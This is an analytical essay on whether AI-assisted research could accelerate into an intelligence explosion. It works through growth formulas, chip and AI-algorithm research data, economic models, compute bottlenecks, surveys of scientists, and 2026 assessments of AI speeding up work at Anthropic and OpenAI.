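One reader of the original posts objected that UberTool had largely succeeded, through the computing industry as a whole. The reader doubted that engineers could place two billion transistors on the next processor without using current processors. Other readers agreed that an explosion was already under way in human society and its machines taken together.

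Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that computer mice had taken over the world, but in a broad, slow cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth. He wanted to reserve the word "foom" for changes that are very fast relative to the people living through them.

The objection matters because the industry did not have two of the team's handicaps. It made nearly all of its own progress, so the 1 percent problem did not apply, and it had the large community that Hanson thought useful tools require. If only those handicaps had held Engelbart back, the industry should have kept speeding up. Instead, chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace, although they partly chose that pace themselves. The laboratory's small size explains why it could not outrun the industry, but the industry's own failure to accelerate probably had more to do with harder problems and with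 work that computers could not yet do.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Hanson and Yudkowsky would both have expected Engelbart to fail, so his case cannot settle their argument. Other evidence could help, such as the history of a large software project, which records who changed what. Hanson is probably right if the program's usefulness comes from thousands of changes by hundreds of people, but he has probably overestimated the importance of small insights if a dozen changes account for most of it.

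Researchers could test Yudkowsky's claim about hidden work by extending an experiment Engelbart described, in which two groups of programmers build the same program, one with new tools and one without. They would also ask both groups to invent a better tool. Yudkowsky would expect the new tools to make the programmers much faster at writing the program but very little better at inventing. Comparing companies should show the effect of depending on outsiders, since companies that make more of their own equipment and software should benefit more from each improvement in their tools.

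The laboratory's records might show whether each new set of tools took less time to build than the last. If build times were still falling when the money ran out, lack of funding would be a better explanation than Hanson's or Yudkowsky's. If they had already stopped falling, more money would probably have bought more tools without making the team much faster at building them.

For AI, the most informative case would be a project that stopped using other people's discoveries. Hanson would expect it to fall behind because it would miss the small insights from outside. Yudkowsky would also expect it to fall behind at first, but not once the AI could do most of the outsiders' thinking itself.

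## When would better tools make research speed up?

Yudkowsky's multiplication factor depended both on how much a new tool helps its makers and on how hard the next improvement is to find. One formula can keep the two apart. It takes the economists' usual equation for research and adds a term for help from tools:

**growth rate of A = c × (R × A<sup>t</sup>)<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>b</sup>**

- A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
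- R is research effort.
- t is help from tools. When A doubles, each researcher gets 2<sup>t</sup> times as much done.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work and lies between 0 and 1. At 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. At 0.5, it takes four times the effort.
- b is difficulty. When A doubles, the same work brings only 1 ÷ 2<sup>b</sup> as much percentage growth.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

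Collecting the powers of A gives

**growth rate of A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λt − b</sup>**

With constant research effort, growth accelerates only if λt is greater than b. If λt is smaller, the technology still improves, but by a shrinking percentage each year.

For the imaginary team whose technology started at level 100, λ was 1, and b was also 1 because difficulty doubled whenever the technology did. When each doubling of the technology multiplied the team's yearly output by 1.5, t was 0.58 and growth slowed. Growth accelerated when the multiple was 2.5, which made t 1.32. If duplicated work had lowered λ to 0.8, the team would have needed a t of 1.25, or a multiple of about 2.4, to keep growth steady.

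The formula applies λ to tools as well as to people, so doubling one researcher's speed has the same effect as adding a second researcher who may repeat the first one's work. This probably understates how much tools help, but it keeps the algebra simple.

### Net difficulty in chips

Bloom and colleagues provide the numbers for chips: research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years while the number of transistors grew by a steady 35 percent a year. With λ set to 1, b − t, or net difficulty, is the number they call β, so when growth is steady,

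**b − t = growth rate of effort ÷ growth rate of technology**

An 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years is about 6.7 percent a year, and 6.7 divided by 35 is 0.19. The figure would be 0.14 if effort rose only 8-fold, and 0.22 if it rose as much as 26-fold.

Like the fall in research productivity, this figure already includes the help computers gave. If better technology did not help chip researchers, t was 0 and b was 0.19. If it made the average researcher ten times as effective over the period, t was 0.15 and b was 0.35. If it made them a thousand times as effective, t was 0.46 and b was 0.65. In all three cases, the same number of researchers would have produced the same chips.

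The figure of 0.19 already includes the help that computers give in designing computers, so anyone who treats it as pure difficulty and then subtracts something for that help counts it twice. A new tool would change the forecast only if it helped more than earlier tools did, or did something they did not do.

### If chips did the research

In this history, people did the research, and better chips did not directly increase the number of researchers. Suppose instead that the researchers are programs running on chips, so that doubling the number of transistors doubles the number of researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, which adds λ to the exponent. If λ is 1, the exponent rises from −0.19 to +0.81, and growth accelerates.

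The table shows how many months each doubling would take, starting from growth of 35 percent a year.

| Doubling | Constant number of researchers | 14% more researchers per doubling, as in the past | Researchers double whenever chips do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 24 | 18 |
| Second | 29 | 24 | 10 |
| Third | 33 | 24 | 6 |
| Fourth | 38 | 24 | 3 |

In the last column, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about three and a half years. No real technology becomes infinite, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

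Growth accelerates if each doubling of transistors adds more than 14 percent to research effort, so research effort can grow more slowly than transistor counts. Duplicated work does not change this threshold. With a λ of 0.5, extra researchers help less, but the same history then implies a net difficulty that is smaller by the same proportion.

The chip industry arguably already had a weak version of this loop. Better chips sold in larger numbers, and the sales paid for more researchers. This feedback was just strong enough to keep growth steady.

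### Factories, experiments and weak links

AI researchers can't run on a better chip until a factory has made it and someone has installed it. If that takes two years, better chips cannot double the speed of research every three months.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses Fermi's uranium pile to show how much such delays matter. The pile's radiation took two minutes to double only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of other atoms. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same multiplication factor on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. A loop that has to wait for new factories is slowed in a similar way, and Yudkowsky worried about an AI that could improve itself without that wait.

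Chip research also needs experiments, and more thinking does not supply more optical equipment or silicon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore splits research effort into thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical inputs, with a weight of 0.3, because about 70 percent of American research spending goes to labour. If only the thinking grows in proportion to A, the exponent in the chip example falls from 0.81 to 0.51, but growth still accelerates.

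However, weights of this kind imply an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. At an elasticity of one half, with the same starting shares, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort only to 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 times its original level. Growth would rise from 35 percent a year to about 61 percent when chips were ten times better, then slow as research became harder, returning to 35 percent when chips were about 500 times better.

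Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt and expect AI research to have some. AI systems will probably help with some parts of the work more than others, and some of those parts have limited room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

### Simulating a whole economy

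Jones and Tonetti combine feedback and weak links in a model of the American economy. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the model, net difficulty is 3, based on the Bloom study, compared with 0.19 for chips.

In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but very slowly. After 20 years, output per person is only 4 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant, and after 40 years it is 19 percent higher.

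The model was run under three different assumptions about the distant future. Machines may eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks may always need people, or the share that needs people may shrink towards zero without reaching it. These assumptions eventually lead to very different economies, including one where growth falls back to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 percent a year. But the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. If the model is right, we will not be able to tell from growth statistics for most of this century which of these futures we are heading for.

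The March 2026 version revised the figures and added a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The last column measures feedback, which has to exceed 1 for growth to explode without population growth.

| Simulation | Output above trend, 2040 | Output above trend, 2060 | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: automation continues as before | 4% | 19% | 1.40 |
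| January: research also becomes 25% more productive, once | 22% | 73% | 1.40 |
| March: automation continues as before | 3% | 13% | 0.95 |
| March: all machines improve as computers have | about 140% | infinite, unless some tasks always need people | 2.06 |

A feedback of 1.40 is well above the threshold, so it may seem odd that so little happens by 2060. Jones and Tonetti explain this with a simplified calculation:

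**years until infinite output = 1 ÷ ((feedback − 1) × starting growth rate)**

Their economy starts at 1.4 percent growth, which gives 1 ÷ (0.40 × 0.014), or about 178 years. For chips that run their own researchers, with feedback of 1.81 and starting growth of 35 percent, the same formula gives the three and a half years found above. Passing the threshold therefore determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly that happens depends just as much on how fast the technology was improving initially.

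In the March version, Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity of substitution between tasks from 0.5 to 0.3. Feedback then fell below 1 in the main case, and growth slowly approaches 19 percent a year instead of exploding. Whether growth explodes in the model depends on this elasticity, which economists know only roughly. The modest gains by 2060 are more robust, since both versions produce them if automation continues at its past pace.

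The row for a one-time gain in research shows why the main case shouldn't be read as a forecast. Jones and Tonetti chose the 25 percent gain only as an illustration, but it multiplies the extra output in 2040 by more than five because it brings the whole acceleration forward.

### Objections to the slow version

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an online essay, points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines on every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, a company will direct its research at a bottleneck if it can profit from removing it.

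That is true, but companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation already reflects much directed research. Intel's engineers wrote a new tool whenever a task became too laborious, and then another task held them up. The incentive can also be weak, as it is for better animal and cell tests that drug companies cannot patent. The objection would change the result much only if AI made bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be.

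The essay's second objection, that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, is harder to answer. A discovery that speeds up AI research counts the same as one that improves washing machines, so the model cannot show a feedback loop in one industry running faster than loops elsewhere. The computer-industry case partly deals with this by assuming that every machine improves quickly, but that is different from assuming that AI first speeds up research on AI.

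The essay also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. This would ease the model's main constraint, which is slowly improving human labour. The essay concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts more of the model but disputes the rate of automation. He thinks that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at every task that economic growth requires, including rewiring old buildings. After that, he argues, it will hardly matter how badly a shortage of human labour limits output. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case in Jones's slides from May 2026.

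This disagreement is more about robots than about economics. If general-purpose robots arrive that soon, the blog's forecast follows fairly naturally, though the blog also predicts that other limits, such as energy, will remain.

Yudkowsky distrusts extrapolation from history for a more basic reason. People invented agriculture, science and computers, but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve itself. Past data show how well human researchers did with better tools, so they are poor evidence about how fast AI researchers would progress.

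He also describes how research could fail to speed up, even with better researchers, if problems get harder quickly enough. In many search problems, each equal step forward takes several times as much computing as the last. If improving AI works the same way, an AI that used its gains to improve itself would get almost nothing from the second round.

### A loop without factories

The loop could be much faster for AI software than for chips. If programmers find a way to run an AI researcher with half the computing power, the same machines can run twice as many researchers as soon as the new program is ready. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, examined whether such a loop could sustain itself. According to Tadepalli, they assumed that AI systems had already fully automated AI research and worked out when progress would then accelerate.

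Even with full automation, the loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, because efficiency must double to double the number of researchers. The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. While growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort, which is the inverse of the net difficulty calculated for chips.

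| | Growth of technology per year | Growth of research effort per year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| AI algorithms | threefold | threefold | 1.0 |
| US economy | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.3 |

The AI figures are rough estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, who measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Chips had a far higher return than AI algorithms have had. AI software gets more attention because it can be improved without building factories, and because its efficiency has been rising quickly.

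A return of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, and the estimates used to calculate the return vary widely. They range from a 1.5-fold to a tenfold improvement a year, depending on the model and the part of the training process. If research effort tripled each year, the return could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. Most of these estimates are also about the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AIs that can work as researchers depends on the cost of running one.

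Tadepalli adds a second condition by separating efficiency (how much AI research a given amount of computing power produces) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). He does this because many economic models imply that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds that implausible.

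Research speeds up only if the tools' efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two sets the pace. Greater efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks that only people can do, while greater capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. As the share of human-only tasks shrinks, people can concentrate on those that remain. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, halving that share raises the ceiling on research almost sixfold.

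He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The uncertainty is large, but efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of his simulations. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The overall figure of 49 percent therefore averages very different results, which depend on a rate of efficiency progress that outsiders cannot measure well.

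Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI will automate all research, so they also estimate how much a more capable model helps. By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to an index of AI capability. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points make research about three times as effective, a gain of roughly 15 percent per point. They estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and at that rate 7 points make research less than twice as effective.

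### Do more researchers need more computers?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no additional computers for experiments, most of the researchers might have to wait. But they could design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, or drop bad ideas before testing them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, wages rose relative to the price of computing. If a 10 percent rise in relative wages leads companies to use 26 percent more computing per employee, the elasticity of substitution is 2.6.

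That is close to Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity, 2.58, which would make computing and researchers good substitutes. A software loop could then accelerate if the return to research was high enough. But leading models were also growing, so a laboratory needed ever more computing power to test an idea at full size. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, an elasticity of zero means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

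The two estimates differ because computing became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. In both estimates, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they did this because computing was getting cheaper, they were probably using it in place of people, but if they did it even though each experiment cost more, they probably had no good alternative.

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Lasting acceleration then depends on the original condition, that help from tools exceeds difficulty even when effort doesn't grow. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

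Small experiments would not necessarily remove the ceiling. If a test at a thousandth of full size is a reliable guide, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests, but this is a one-time gain. The ceiling would keep rising only if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. They took that proportion from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the assumed proportion would distort the results only if the true proportion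 changed over time. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such a change, because a fixed proportion implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive and offered no better estimate. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, computing power is probably a bottleneck.

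Training could run short of computing power too, even if experiments did not. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly when a company trains very large models. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, once algorithms have outgrown the computers available for training, further discoveries don't raise capability until the company gets more machines.

A company whose AI earns more money can buy those machines, so computing power is fixed only in the short run. But new machines need chips, so factories again limit how fast the loop can run.

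## Is AI one more research tool, or does it replace the researcher?

Until recently, computers took over calculating, drawing and searching, while people came up with the ideas. Many scientists now use AI in much the same way, to get through routine work faster. But in mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has begun to supply ideas too, and AI companies are using their models to help build the next ones.

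### Seven hours a week

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who saves seven hours of a 40-hour week can do about 21 percent more work, or about 16 percent more in a 50-hour week. That is close to the 15 percent gain in publications that campus computers brought to calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences.

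The figure may be too high because the scientists estimated their own time savings. Hall also points out, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that they came from online panels, where frequent users of AI may be over-represented. Checking the AI's output takes up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it this way.

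The savings also come from only some stages of research. About 44 percent of the scientists said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent. We would expect this from Amdahl's law if ideas and analysis get faster but experiments don't.

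Records of what scientists ask AI to do show a similar pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, and not for the problems they found hardest. Computers spread across campuses in much the same way, mostly to subjects that already involved a lot of arithmetic. All three studies come at least partly from companies that sell AI, though the finding about hard problems does little to promote their products.

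### More papers, narrower topics

The number of papers has risen faster than the reported savings in time. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work on the website arXiv before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" in its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) describes the one-year ban that arXiv announced in May for authors who clearly had not checked their AI's output. In October arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, but submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month.

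Twice as many papers could mean twice as much science, the same science split into smaller pieces, or something in between. When campuses got computers, citations per paper also rose, which made the gain in output more believable. Citations take years to build up, so nobody can apply that test to papers from 2026 yet.

There is more evidence on older kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao and co-authors, 2026) examined about 41 million natural science papers published since 1980. Scientists who used AI in their research published three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. These differences probably reflect the scientists as much as the AI they used. Early users of campus computers had likewise been ahead of their colleagues before the computers arrived.

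Hao and co-authors also found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and that scientists following up the same work engaged less with one another. They suggest that AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data. Some scientists in the Codreanu survey reported a similar shift towards safer questions. The campus computers seem to have had the opposite effect, since papers that mentioned them combined more unusual sources.

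### Programmers misjudge their own speed

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a test much like one Engelbart had once described for his tools. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

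This is a good reason to be careful with the seven hours, since the scientists who reported them did not time their work either. But the first trial is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones in 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. Many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably missed the cases where AI helped most. Coding agents have become much more capable since these trials.

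### Machines with the main idea

Suppose a company wants to connect a thousand towns by cable and knows what every possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that joins them all is called a minimum spanning tree. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a way to compute one in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of possible links. But their method makes random choices, and for decades nobody found a linear-time method that didn't.

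The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a result in November 2026. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The three verified, simplified and clarified the result.

Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about data that a computer has to read piece by piece. It implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer these questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The program Lean certified the proof, and human experts have since read and understood it.

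In both cases the machine found the central idea, while people chose the problem and interpreted the answer. This is closer to Ashby's amplifier than to Licklider's partnership, in which people were to supply the hypotheses.

Both problems were old and precisely stated, however, so people had already formulated the questions. AI is starting to help with that too. Liao and colleagues report that scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they are exploring research directions. When they are working on a specific research question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask for criticism.

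We can't measure research productivity from either proof without knowing what the runs cost and how many other problems the same systems tried and failed to solve. Old conjectures may also be a stock of well-posed problems, like the calculations that were waiting for the first campus computers. If so, the systems will solve the easiest ones first.

### Where answers are cheap to check

Suppose a research group used to have ten ideas a month, tested them all, and found that one in twenty worked. AI now gives it a hundred ideas of the same quality each month. If the ideas are proofs that a computer can check, the group can test all hundred and have five successes a month instead of one every two months. But if each test is a laboratory experiment and the group can still run only ten a month, its successes don't increase. They double if AI can also pick ten ideas that are twice as likely to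 work.

Scannell calls the quality of that choice predictive validity, and drug companies have found it hard to improve. Codreanu makes the same comparison in Hall's article, saying that formal rules can settle whether a proof is correct, but testing a predicted protein function requires making the protein and trying it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

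When answers are quick and easy to check, developers can also use the checks to train the models. They can have a model attempt thousands of mathematical or programming problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. A year-long animal experiment can't supply feedback at that rate. We would therefore expect AI to become good at mathematics and code sooner than at laboratory science, even if the thinking involved were equally hard.

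Data matter as well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science. Those fields depend on experiments, but scientists had already run and recorded many of them.

Robots could raise the limit on new experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that the experiments robots can run are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That would require far more experiments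 each year, or far better ways of choosing them.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs, but testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes time and expensive chips.

A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95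 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

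If AI really did double the pace, it must have helped the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To get from two units to four while training runs grow at their old rate, algorithms have to contribute three.
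2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the result without extra computing takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help each month.

Cotra estimates that researchers got perhaps ten times as much help, with a wide margin of error, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If that is right, the company made only twice as much progress with that help. In earlier decades, the help researchers got from computers also grew more than their progress did, though on a much larger scale.

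### Counting computers as well as people

Cotra's calculation assumes that the researchers did not also get many more computers for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that they probably did. If AI lets researchers produce three times as many ideas worth testing, the company has a strong incentive to give them three times the computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

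**software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing<sup>0.45</sup>**

Progress triples if labour and computing both triple, but if only labour grows, it has to grow more than sevenfold to triple progress. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but the computing power used for research is separate.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, attributes 44 percent of the total acceleration to AI's help with labour, 36 percent to extra research computing, and 20 percent to other causes. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

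Tadepalli did not have Anthropic's records, and inferred the split from what a sensible company would do. The inference assumes that extra computing power doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more of it. If the cost of the next unit rose 2.5-fold each time usage doubled, AI's share would go back up to 80 percent. One could also reasonably give AI all the credit, because the extra computers were worth having only once AI was producing more ideas to test.

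For research productivity, though, the extra computers count as effort no matter who deserves the credit. METR examined Anthropic's staffing and computing, but the public version of its findings does not give enough detail for a full count of research effort. A rough calculation has to use the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that research effort on AI algorithms has been tripling every year. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about sixteen months apart, so effort would have grown a little more than fourfold between them. If the pace of progress doubled, research productivity would still have fallen by about half.

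Without the acceleration it would have fallen by about three-quarters, so this is a considerable improvement. AI may be helping enormously with problems that are getting harder almost as fast, or it may be helping moderately while most of the progress comes from companies spending more. Cotra's estimate of tenfold help points to the first explanation, and Tadepalli's argument partly supports the second.

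### OpenAI's prediction errors

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), from OpenAI, gives a different measure of progress. Companies begin by training a model to predict text, and log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly it does on text it has not seen. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 in the usual units, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which means that it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among about 2.5 possible continuations. A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of 0.76, equivalent to about 2.1 continuations.

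*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on part of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Much of that factor of seven comes from how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It had dropped by about 0.08 in roughly a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the pace of 2026 is only about twice as fast as that.

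A commenter called gw (2026) offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't depend on AI. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. A company executive had described the model released around March 2026 in similar terms. The explanation fits the timing well and would mean that the steep part of the curve was temporary, as OpenAI caught up, though AI could still have contributed to the fix. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data.

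Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and not just predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this as a reason not to rely on loss alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss, though o3 scored much higher on an index of capability (149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o).

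In 2026, better text prediction may not have brought a similar gain in general ability. General indexes of capability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss (its models' error in predicting text), according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long reasoning before they answer. A model that predicts text much better may gain less from such reasoning, so its overall ability improves less than its loss suggests.

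The sevenfold figure also doesn't account for research effort. If effort tripled every year, it was roughly 9 to 16 times as large in mid-2026 as in the middle of the earlier period, so even a sevenfold gain in pace would mean lower research productivity. Part of the gain may not come from research, since larger training runs reduce loss without new discoveries.

### One speed-up or many

People who expect a fast loop have a stronger case than they did a year ago. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence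 within a year. Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could come in rapid succession as soon as 2027, as they have in mathematics. Within AI research, AI is best at writing software and proposing algorithms, and the results go straight into the next model.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but doubt that it has to end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they expect AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The backlog of untested hypotheses supports their view for laboratory science. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where a company can run thousands of experiments inside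 a data centre. But METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, and AI researchers also have to decide which problems matter, a skill that is harder to score.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more specific doubt in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to the same period, though one of its four measures, which allows models few attempts and no outside tools, shows none. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company has therefore had one speed-up, and Anthropic's may be a later instance of the same gain from reasoning. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but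 thinks AI is now the main cause.

We should be able to tell these explanations apart during 2027. If Anthropic's faster pace is a late gain from reasoning, or from catching up on pretraining, it should hold steady or slow as the easy improvements run out. If AI's help is compounding, the pace should rise again, by more than the growth in computing power and staff can explain.
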